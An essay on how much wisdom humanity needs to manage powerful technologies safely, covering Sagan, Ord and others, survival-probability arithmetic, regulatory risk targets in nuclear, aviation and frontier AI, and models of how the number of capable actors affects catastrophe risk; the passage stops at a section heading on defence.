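# How much wisdom would be needed to handle very powerful technology safely, and how it could be defined and measured

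## The claim that technological power has outgrown wisdom

Many scientists, philosophers and technologists believe that humanity's technological power is growing faster than its wisdom to use that power well. They usually warn that if the gap keeps widening, somebody will eventually use a powerful technology, by accident or on purpose, in a way from which civilisation cannot recover. Nuclear weapons first made this warning concrete. Its proponents now worry at least as much about engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI).

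The claim is familiar enough that people often repeat it as fact, but it leaves open how much wisdom is needed. If humanity has too little for its tools, then presumably some greater amount would be enough, and there ought to be a way to tell whether a government, a company or a whole species has it.

### From the atomic bomb to AI

In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) dates the first serious worry about human survival to around 1900, when H. G. Wells lectured on the ways humanity might fail. After 1945, many of the scientists who had developed the atomic bomb took up this concern, as did the British philosopher Bertrand Russell.

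Russell gave the argument its current form in *Knowledge and Wisdom*, a short essay from the early 1950s. He argued that knowledge and skill help people achieve foolish or cruel purposes just as much as good ones, so every gain in knowledge increases both the harm that unwise people can do and the need for wisdom. One of his examples was a physicist who studies the atom out of curiosity and unintentionally gives lunatics the means to destroy the human race. Another was a medical researcher who reduces infant mortality and unintentionally causes a food shortage. The second example has held up poorly, since living standards in most of Asia have risen along with its population, and it shows that even Russell found it hard to predict which discoveries people would lack the wisdom to handle.

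Later writers quote the American astronomer Carl Sagan's wording of this claim. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) wrote that many dangers come from science and technology, but that the deeper cause is that we have become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He rejected giving up the technology, which meant that our wisdom had to change instead. He argued that a society that suppressed invention would have to hand great powers to whoever did the suppressing, and that a return to hunting and gathering would feed a few tens of millions of people at most and leave them helpless against the next large asteroid.

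*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) applies Sagan's thought to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ord argues that the agricultural, scientific and industrial revolutions each added to human power until, with the atomic bomb, humanity became able to destroy itself, while wisdom grew "only falteringly, if at all". He puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century at about one in a hundred, and existential risk in the twenty-first at about one in six, but offers both as rough estimates open to revision.

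Other writers focus on whether wisdom is growing fast enough to keep up with technology. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) argued that wisdom in managing technology must keep pace with its power, and that learning from mistakes is no longer good enough for the most powerful technologies. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes on catastrophic risk, went further on the podcast Future Thinkers. He claimed that a civilisation inevitably destroys itself if its ability to affect the world grows exponentially and the quality of its choices doesn't improve equally fast. He reasoned that rivals have to match each other's power, so their total power keeps rising until it exceeds what the world can bear.

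The Center for Humane Technology, an American organisation that campaigns on the social effects of technology, uses the phrase "the wisdom gap" for the distance between the growing, interconnected complexity of the world's problems and people's ability to make sense of them. It argues that technology widens this gap in two ways. Easily produced disinformation, convincing fake images and 3D-printed guns make the problems harder, and products that exploit human weaknesses, such as the need for social approval, make people less able to understand them. This differs from Sagan's comparison because it compares complexity with understanding. It also adds the possibility that a technology can reduce the wisdom of the people who have to manage it.

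In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the claim about the technology his own company builds. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay, begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei expected AI to give humanity almost unimaginable power soon, and thought it deeply unclear whether humanity's social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it".

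### One word, several meanings

These authors agree on the warning and mean different things by wisdom.

| Author | What has grown | What has failed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Knowledge and skill | A sense of proportion, good choice of ends, impartiality |
| Sagan | World-altering powers | Consideration, foresight, trustworthy political institutions |
| Ord | The power to destroy humanity's future | Maturity, coordination, foresight |
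| Tegmark | The power of technology | Foresight, and incentives that reward cooperation |
| Center for Humane Technology | The complexity of problems | Sense-making and collective action |
| Schmachtenberger, on Future Thinkers | The ability to affect the world | Good choices, which depend on reliable shared information |
| Amodei | The power that AI confers | The maturity of whole systems |

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said on the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026 that restraint is the central value in every spiritual or religious tradition's definition of wisdom.

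The differences matter because a person or a society can have one of these qualities and lack the others. Tegmark blames overfishing and global warming on bad Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing course alone, though everyone would gain if all changed together. Fishing fleets in such a situation may already understand what they are doing to the stock, so better sense-making would not save it. Restraint is not enough by itself either. In an earlier conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger offered a thought experiment about the invention of the plough. A people that reveres the buffalo refuses to castrate and whip animals to pull a plough. Its neighbours are willing to, and they harvest a surplus, grow in number and displace the first people, who lose all influence over what comes next. Coordination can also fail, since a group can cooperate well in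 pursuit of a terrible end, which is why Russell included the choice of ends in his definition.

A test of wisdom would therefore look quite different depending on whose definition it followed. None of these writers says how much wisdom would be enough. Sagan uses the word "commensurately", and Harris quotes Schmachtenberger's saying that the power of gods calls for the commensurate wisdom, love and prudence of gods, but neither man names a unit for comparing power with wisdom. Harris comes closest to a number when he suggests that a young engineer who adjusts a social media feed affects twenty dimensions of people's lives while thinking about three, which leaves a gap of seventeen. He offers these figures as an illustration and did not measure them. Amodei's essay defines powerful AI by six properties, including ability beyond that of a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and a working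 speed 10 to 100 times that of a human, but it has no comparable list for the maturity that such a system would call for. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that the claim that technological power has outgrown wisdom lacks detail, and these texts support him on this point.

### What "exponential" adds

An exponential technology grows in power, reach or affordability by a roughly constant percentage a year, so it keeps doubling. Suppose a laboratory procedure costs $1 million today, and the amount of it a dollar buys grows by 41 per cent a year, so the price halves every two years. After ten years the procedure costs about $31,000. After twenty it costs less than $1,000, which a student can afford. The last two years add as much to what a fixed budget will buy as the previous eighteen combined. Now suppose the agency overseeing the procedure improves by 2 per cent a year. After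 twenty years it is about one and a half times as good at overseeing a procedure that costs about a thousandth as much.

Tegmark's reason for expecting such curves is that people use each generation of technology to design the next, so one doubling helps bring about another. Schmachtenberger, in saying "no matter what", assumes that the quality of choice has to grow at the same kind of rate as power. That may be true of some technologies, but it has to be shown for each one, from how it spreads and what it can do. A procedure that becomes a thousand times cheaper may still be harmless. If it is dangerous, one well-made rule at the point of sale might cover a thousand buyers as well as it covers ten, so the agency would not need to become a thousand times better.

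### Steward, demand, capacity and hazard rate

Power and wisdom cannot be measured on the same scale, so the claim is easier to test when restated in terms of stewardship, which means keeping a powerful technology from causing catastrophe while still getting its benefits. The steward may be a person, a firm, a state, a set of institutions or humanity as a whole. Demand is how good the steward must be for a given technology to stay acceptably safe, and capacity is how good the steward actually is. Both describe the quality of stewardship, so they can in principle share a scale.

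The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year or century, provided none has happened yet. Ord's estimate of one in six is a hazard rate for this century. If the rate stayed the same in every later century, humanity would have about a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for five centuries and a 16 per cent chance of avoiding it for ten, which is why he calls the level unsustainable. He uses the fossil record to put the risk from all natural causes at no more than about one in 10,000 a century.

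The claim that technological power has outgrown wisdom raises three questions: how much wisdom a technology requires, how much its stewards have, and whether the gap between the two is growing. The trend alone does not show whether stewards are safe, because those with more wisdom than they need can remain safe for decades as their margin shrinks, while those with far too little are in danger even during a decade of rapid improvement.

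Most of the evidence these authors offer concerns only half of the third question, the growth of power. The evidence about wisdom is thinner and mixed. Sagan tells how the chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerant overlooked their effect on the ozone layer, and how a few scientists noticed, possibly in time, after which the world almost stopped making them. Harris points out that India and Pakistan kept cooperating over their shared rivers while at war, and that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox. But Ord puts the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in nuclear war at between 10 and 50 per cent. The authors also disagree about the trend in wisdom. Ord doubts that it has grown much, while Tegmark thought it gained real momentum in 2015, when research on keeping AI beneficial went mainstream.

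If the hazard rate rose from one in a hundred to one in six, as Ord estimates, then demand outgrew capacity. But because the rate depends on both, his estimates do not show how much capacity has to improve.

### What a minimum would be for

Sagan's work on asteroid deflection shows why the question of how much wisdom is needed should be answered separately. A nuclear explosion close to an asteroid could push it off a collision course with Earth. He and the astronomer Steven Ostro observed that anyone who could do this reliably could also push a harmless asteroid onto a collision course. For one object about a kilometre across, Sagan estimated that roughly 60 megatons in the right place would be enough to do this, which a small number of existing warheads could supply. He put the chance of an impact killing much of humanity in the next century at almost one in a thousand, and thought it more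 likely that deflection technology would get into the wrong hands in the same period. So he advised governments to track asteroids but to put off moving them until the potential for misuse was much lower, which he expected to take at least decades and probably centuries.

Sagan's figures imply a minimum standard for the system's stewards, although he did not derive it. Building the system reduces the total danger only if they can keep the chance of misuse below about one in a thousand per century, so they should wait until they can. This assumes that the system would stop every natural impact and that a deliberate impact would do as much harm as a natural one. Without such a figure, Sagan could ask only for "significant strides" in world politics, with no way to tell when they were enough.

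The same choice between proceeding, waiting and restricting arises for other technologies. Restriction suits a technology that requires more wisdom than anyone available to manage it is likely to have, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies that some discoveries may be of that kind. Waiting and restricting also carry risks. Sagan thought that humanity would surely perish if it was too slow to learn to move asteroids, and Ord argues that without technology, accumulated natural risks would eventually drive humanity extinct. Stating a minimum level of wisdom would prevent cautious people from raising the requirement indefinitely and developers from simply announcing that they had met it.

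Setting a minimum level of wisdom takes several steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. The first is to choose a risk target, the highest chance of catastrophe over a stated period that people will accept as safe enough. In a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord said the first great task was to reach a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, and a questioner asked him what odds would count as low. The target, the number of actors who hold the technology and the speed at which it changes together determine how much wisdom is needed. The next step is to decide who or what must have it, because sensible citizens can have a reckless government and a careful company can have reckless rivals. These questions need answers before it is worth defining wisdom by things an observer can check, measuring it in individuals, AI advisers and institutions,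 and comparing the results with how stewards have behaved in the past. An assessor could use all of this to propose a pass mark, the measured level at or above which a steward counts as adequate, and try it on a live case such as advanced AI at the end of 2026. Whether anyone can state a minimum depends on how many of these steps the evidence can support.

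## Deciding how safe is safe enough, and for how long

"Safely" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the harm to avoid, the period covered and the highest chance of that harm that people will accept. A one-in-a-thousand chance could refer to one rocket launch, a year of running a chemical plant or a century of nuclear deterrence. If a government promises to handle a technology safely without specifying any of these, nobody could show that it had broken its promise.

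The choice of period matters little for ordinary accidents, because a regulator can convert deaths per year into deaths per decade. It matters much more for an existential catastrophe, which can happen only once and leaves no chance to improve safety afterwards. An annual risk that seems very low over ten years may make such a catastrophe very likely over ten thousand.

### Survival over many periods

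Write r₁ for the chance of catastrophe in the first period, r₂ for the chance in the second provided the first went well, and so on. Humanity has to get through each period in turn, so its chance of surviving T periods is the product

S(T) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T).

If the yearly risk r stays the same, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, according to the online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37 per cent.

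The table applies the formula to several paths, some of which start from Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 6 a century, constant | 16% | 1 in 83 million | 0 |
| 1% a century, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 12, 1 in 18, 1 in 24 and so on | 60% | 41% | 0 |
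| 1 in 6, falling by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 in 6, halving each century | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |

A chance of surviving for ever requires the risk per century to fall fast enough that the sum of all the risks stays finite. For a small risk r, the chance of surviving the century, 1 − r, is very close to e^(−r), so the chance of surviving every century is roughly e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If the risk is one in six this century, one in twelve in the next and one in eighteen in the one after, it keeps falling towards zero, but the sum 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/18 + … grows slowly without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. If the risk instead halves each century, the sum 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + … is only 1/3, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 70 per cent (the approximation e^(−1/3) gives 72).

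The starting level also matters a great deal. A risk that starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century leaves humanity a 90 per cent chance of long-term survival. If it starts at one in six, that chance is 17 per cent. And if this century's risk really is one in six, no later improvement can raise the overall chance of survival above 83 per cent.

### Existential security and the time of perils

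Ord wants humanity to reach existential security, his term for a lastingly low level of risk. *what is existential security*, a commentary on his book, quotes his reasoning at length. He treats the total risk over humanity's whole future as a budget that nobody can refill, so each generation has to use as little of it as possible. A constant risk of 1 per cent a century would be too high, because humanity would then last 100 centuries on average, only about 5 per cent of the time it has already existed. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, the total over all future centuries would stay within about 10 per cent.

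The commentary adds that a constant yearly risk would also be safe enough if it was tiny and the future has an end, for instance when the last stars die in about a trillion years. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1 per cent by then.

The risk has to keep falling, but Ord thinks this may not require stewards who keep getting better forever. An institution that manages one century's risks well may still exist in the next, so constant effort could produce a declining risk. Humanity may also run out of new dangerous technologies to invent.

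In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models a related idea of Sagan's, the "time of perils". The risk per century stays at a high level r for N centuries, while humanity learns to manage its technology, and then drops to a much lower level. The chance of reaching safety is (1 − r)^N. Thorstad sets r at 20 per cent, which gives a 64 per cent chance of getting through two centuries, 33 per cent for five, 11 per cent for ten and about one in 70,000 for fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, who may well survive a weekend but will almost certainly die within a year.

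How long humanity can expect to survive also depends on the level of risk after the perils. At 1 per cent a century, it could expect roughly 100 further centuries, and at 0.01 per cent, roughly 10,000 centuries, or a million years. Thorstad keeps this later risk constant, so in his model catastrophe is only delayed, though for a long time. Existential security in Ord's sense would require the risk to decline further or the future to have a known end.

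A drop from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent is a 200-fold reduction, and Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom could bring it about. He takes the example of uniting the world under one decision-maker. For a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, this would multiply the number of people its government represents by twenty, and the importance the government attaches to existential risk by at most twenty. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. But this argument is about how much a government would care, and a government that cared twenty times as much might reduce the risk by far more than twenty times, or by far less. The argument also leaves out the arms races that unity would end. Still, Thorstad is right that anyone who expects wisdom to end the perils needs to explain how it could reduce the risk this much.

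*Extinction risk and longtermism* uses the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks, which last as long as a dangerous condition does, and transition risks, which humanity faces only while passing from one condition to another. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, so the right target is a limit on the risk per year, and their stewards have to be good for as long as the arsenals exist. The arrival of AI far more capable than people may be a transition, after which the danger might largely disappear. The right target would then be a limit on the total risk, and stewards who do well for a decade might be enough.

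The essay also points out that nobody knows the rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 per cent a year and 0.01 per cent a year are equally believable, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate. Compounding a single best guess over a long period can therefore make humanity's survival look much less likely than the evidence warrants.

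### Targets that regulators have set

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to choose numbers. In 1954, the US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power without defining it. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers had no method for calculating the risk of a whole reactor until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its safety objectives better. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986 and has not changed them since.

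The NRC set its limits relative to the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. Industry guidance for advanced reactors converts these limits into annual risks of five in 10 million for prompt death and two in a million for fatal cancer.

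Nobody can observe risks that small, so engineers use more manageable substitutes. One benchmark is less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year of severe damage to the core. Among a hundred reactors that each just met it, such damage would happen about once a century. Another benchmark, for a large release of radiation before people nearby could leave, is one in 100,000. The NRC (1998) says the commissioners wanted the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". It also notes that because the goals are yearly averages, a reactor can meet them despite short periods of much higher risk, such as during some kinds of shutdown work.

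Two omissions from the NRC's safety goals matter more for the question of wisdom. The 1983 version left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks. In 1987 its advisory committee asked for a separate objective for how well people run a plant, but nobody had yet developed one. The commissioners agreed in 1990 that good operation was vital, and accepted that they could not quantify it as they had the rest. One of the most carefully built safety targets in any industry therefore covers equipment much better than it covers the people responsible for it. The newest American rule also leaves room for judgement. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must demonstrate safety partly through comprehensive risk metrics that the NRC finds acceptable.

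Britain uses two limits to sort risks into three regions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, first published its approach for nuclear power in 1988, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the present three-region scheme to a 1992 revision. A risk of death above one in 10,000 a year to a member of the public is intolerable, whatever the benefits. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further step would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries. Some of the people who apply the scheme criticise it, including the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived,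 misunderstood and misapplied*.

The most famous safety limit comes from aviation. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), American guidance from 1988 allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of each failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Engineers started from the accident record, allowed about one serious accident from system failures in 10 million flight-hours, and divided that allowance among roughly a hundred possible failures.

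All of these limits concern accidents that the rest of the world survives, but one reported limit concerned an accident that nobody would have survived. In 1942 physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led part of the project. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million, and that it was slightly less.

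The story is doubtful. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gives no such figure and says he insisted on a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. In the surviving technical report, written in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argue that there was a margin of safety because the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. They also recommend further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. If Compton did name the limit, it meant accepting an expected loss of about 7,000 lives from a world population of 2.3 billion, before counting anyone not yet born.

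Risk limits for individuals convert easily into risk limits for humanity, because if a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of dying in it would equal the risk that it happened.

| Rule | As stated | As a limit on human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100 a century |
| Aviation, one type of failure | 1 in a billion an hour | 1 in 1,100 a century |
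| HSE, broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 10,000 a century |
| NRC, prompt death | 5 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20,000 a century |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million, once | 3 in a million for one test |
| NRC's 0.1 per cent rule, applied to Ord's ceiling for natural extinction | 0.1% of 1 in 10,000 a century | 1 in 10 million a century |

Over a century, which has nearly 900,000 hours, aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour allows more risk than Britain's limit of one in a million per year. The regulators' limits differ by a factor of 100,000 when converted to risk per century, so they cannot settle what the target should be. But Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century exceeds all of them and is about seventeen times the loosest.

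Even that comparison makes the present look better than it should, because these limits apply to one person's risk and ignore how many people die together. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, using a coefficient of 1.2. If that coefficient is an exponent, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 separate deaths, and each death in an extinction would count as nearly a hundred. The committee was thinking of reactors, and the NRC's final goals contain no such weighting. But anyone who accepts the committee's reasoning should want the limit on extinction risk to be far lower than the limit on an individual's risk.

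### What AI developers and their regulators have adopted

AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these capability thresholds with the numerical limits used in aviation and British nuclear regulation. One such threshold is giving "meaningful uplift" to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. Developers undertake to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches the threshold. To turn a capability threshold into a risk target, an assessor would also have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed despite the safeguards, and how many people would die.

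Sixteen AI developers promised to set thresholds at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) examines what followed and judges that the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that thresholds vary between developers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against established risk management. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

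The developer xAI is one exception. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technology, credits xAI with defining catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage. This puts a number on the harm, which is one of the three things a target needs.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. It commits signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and give reasons for them, though each developer still chooses the level (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets the code as requiring each developer to describe in its framework how it will comply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, defines the harm in numbers, as more than 50 people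 killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but sets no acceptable probability for it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the leading companies' fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) shows what a complete version would look like. The developer first states a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. It then chooses one indicator of how dangerous the model is and another of how strong the controls are. The tolerance and the level of danger together determine the minimum level of control. A minimum level of wisdom would be defined the same way, with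 the steward's capacity in place of the controls. Without a stated tolerance, the minimum is undefined, even with good measurements of the model and the steward.

### Whether anyone could check the number

Critics can fairly object that nobody can verify a limit as precise as one in 10,000 a century. The catastrophe has never happened, and a few decades without one cannot confirm a risk that low. Nuclear regulators have decades of reactor data and still acknowledge this problem. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee wrote of a fundamental inability to calculate precise values of risk, with causes including imperfect physics and inevitable gaps in the analysis.

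A calculation may also be wrong as a whole, as Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have argued. Suppose that a team calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, that one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, and that the true chance when there is an error averages one in a hundred. The possibility of error alone contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure the team reported. A more exact calculation would hardly help. The team would need independent ways to check its argument, which the 1946 report on the atmosphere called for.

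The objection is strongest when the estimated risk is close to the target. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord offers his estimates only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. But his estimate of one in six is more than 1,600 times a target of one in 10,000, so even if it were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be more than 16 times the target. Someone who thinks he is wrong by a factor of several thousand has a real disagreement with him about the world, and the target makes that disagreement easier to state.

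Nuclear engineers also made small risk numbers easier to check by splitting them up. The NRC's advisers thought it too difficult to demonstrate that a core would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, so they set separate objectives for preventing a melt and for containing one. If a core melts at most once in 10,000 years and the containment fails in at most one melt out of ten, there is at most one large release in 100,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if whatever melts the core does not also make the containment more likely to fail. Because of the uncertainties, the NRC does not use such numbers as licensing requirements, and its advisers defended them as a yardstick that would make engineering judgement more consistent. A risk target can do the same for a new technology, but it cannot be used to certify anyone as safe.

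### Who accepted the risk

The people who would bear a risk have rarely chosen it. Compton's colleagues consulted nobody outside a secret project about the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and AI developers choose thresholds for people who have never heard of them. HSE took a modest step towards consent in the document that set out its limits for nuclear power. Responding to the view that public discussion merely stirs up objections, it said that people should have an accurate account of industrial risks and how industry controls them. Publishing a risk lets people argue about it, but it doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

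Regulators allow for consent when they set risk limits and goals. Britain tolerates a risk of up to one in 1,000 a year for workers, who have some choice and receive wages, and one in 10,000 for the public. The NRC's goals compare the societal risks of nuclear power with those of other ways of generating electricity, since the public would otherwise get its electricity from another risky source. Both approaches work less well for an existential catastrophe, because its victims would include people in countries that gained little from the technology, and the loss would extend to future generations, who cannot consent. This is a reason to choose a target towards the strict end of the range.

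This does not justify demanding unanimous consent or zero risk, because delaying a technology also imposes risks on people who did not choose them, as Sagan's asteroids illustrate. The people who must live with the result can at least have a say in setting the acceptable level of risk. The NRC's advisers treated choosing safety criteria as a mainly social and political task, separate from the engineers' task of estimating the risk. In AI, the company that builds the system still sets the criteria and estimates the risk, even under the European code.

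## Working out what the number of actors demands

A risk target covers a technology as a whole, so everyone who could cause the catastrophe has to share it. If two governments hold the technology, each may account for half of the permitted risk, but if a hundred thousand people hold it, each may account for only one part in a hundred thousand. A standard of care that was ample for a government is then far too lax. The demand for wisdom therefore rises as a technology spreads, even if the technology becomes no more destructive.

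### Sharing out the permitted risk

The physician John Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put this into a formula. He wanted to know how long a civilisation lasts once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to end it. His model has two parameters: E, the number of actors with that power, and P, the chance that any one of them triggers the catastrophe in a given year. The civilisation gets through a year only if none of the E actors does so, which has probability (1 − P)^E. Its chance of surviving y years is

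S(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

When P is small, this is very close to e^(−E × P × y). It falls to one half when E × P × y equals the natural logarithm of 2, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. The median depends only on the product of E and P, so having ten times as many actors shortens it as much as making every actor ten times as dangerous.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, the American index of biomedical papers, for people who had published in the relevant fields. He took publication as a sign that they had the skills, and arrived at about 180,000 people. Nobody can count P this way, because it depends on people's psychology and the state of their society. Even optimistic values of P gave human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. A median of one century would mean that each of the 180,000 had a yearly chance of about 1 in 26 million of ending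 civilisation. The chance of survival halves with each median survival time that passes, so after 80 of them only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain. Sotos offers this as a reason why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations.

The mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already given a gloomier answer to the same puzzle. He argued that every species that learns to travel in space will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then destroy it by designing a disease to kill everyone. If 180,000 actors each had only about a 1 in 5 million chance per year of carrying out such an attack, the median survival time would be just 20 years. Cooper did not think humanity's case was hopeless, and the paper also covers possible ways to prevent an attack.

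Sotos's formula can also run backwards, from a target to what it demands. For a chosen chance of survival S over y years, the highest yearly risk that each actor may run is approximately

P = −ln(S) / (E × y).

The table applies this to two targets. One is a 95 per cent chance of surviving a century, which is looser than any of the regulators' limits. The other is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per century, which British safety regulators would call broadly acceptable.

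| Number of actors | Highest yearly risk for each, 95% survival over a century | Highest yearly risk for each, 1 in 10,000 a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,950 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 2 million |
| 9 (states with nuclear weapons) | 1 in 17,500 | 1 in 9 million |
| 180,000 | 1 in 350 million | 1 in 180 billion |

With good leaders, careful procedures and reliable equipment, two governments might conceivably each keep their yearly risk below 1 in 3,900. But if the yearly limit were 1 in 350 million per person, only about one person in 9 million could be expected to cause a catastrophe over a 40-year career. No interview, training course or oath can select people that reliably.

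### How far to trust the count

Publishing papers is a rough guide to who is dangerous. Many authors contribute one specialised step to a large project and could not complete it alone, while people in secret state programmes may publish nothing. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, lists among the "myths" of its field the idea that amateur biology has created a pool of knowledge and equipment for terrorists. This is a reason not to count everyone who owns some equipment. But the paper predates AI systems that could coach a novice, so it provides little evidence about the count today.

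The model also assumes that all actors are equally dangerous. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater danger comes from many people with few resources or a few actors with many. They assumed that an attack needs several independent steps, that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one, and that power is distributed very unequally. Under these assumptions, the culprit is likely to be a powerful actor, although weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

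Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance of completing any step of a task, 100,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance, and all are equally willing to try. If the task has six steps, the strong actors account for 98 per cent of the expected successes. If it has three, the weak actors account for 93 per cent. A technology that removes a few difficult steps can therefore shift most of the expected successes from a few strong actors to many weak ones, even if nobody's motives change.

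People disagree about which of these problems the world has now. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of biological terrorism mostly to technological limits and warns that AI could remove them. In a passage quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson complain instead that AI companies concentrate on lone terrorists and pay too little attention to states and organised groups. Both views fit the arithmetic of steps, but they differ over how many difficult steps are left.

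Sotos's formula assumes that each actor acts independently. If a war or a violent ideology moves many of them at once, the attempts cluster in a few years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than the formula gives for the same average P. In the extreme case where all 180,000 would respond to the same trigger, the yearly risk is P instead of 180,000 times P. Imitation, however, raises the risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea, so a first attack that civilisation survived would raise P afterwards.

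Neither the number of actors nor the risk each one poses is likely to stay constant for a century. If 180,000 actors each posed a yearly risk of 1 in 350 million, the chance of surviving the century would be 95 per cent if their number stayed constant, but 63 per cent if it doubled every 20 years. To keep the chance at 95 per cent despite that growth, each actor's risk would have to halve every 20 years.

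### Defence as a way to lower E

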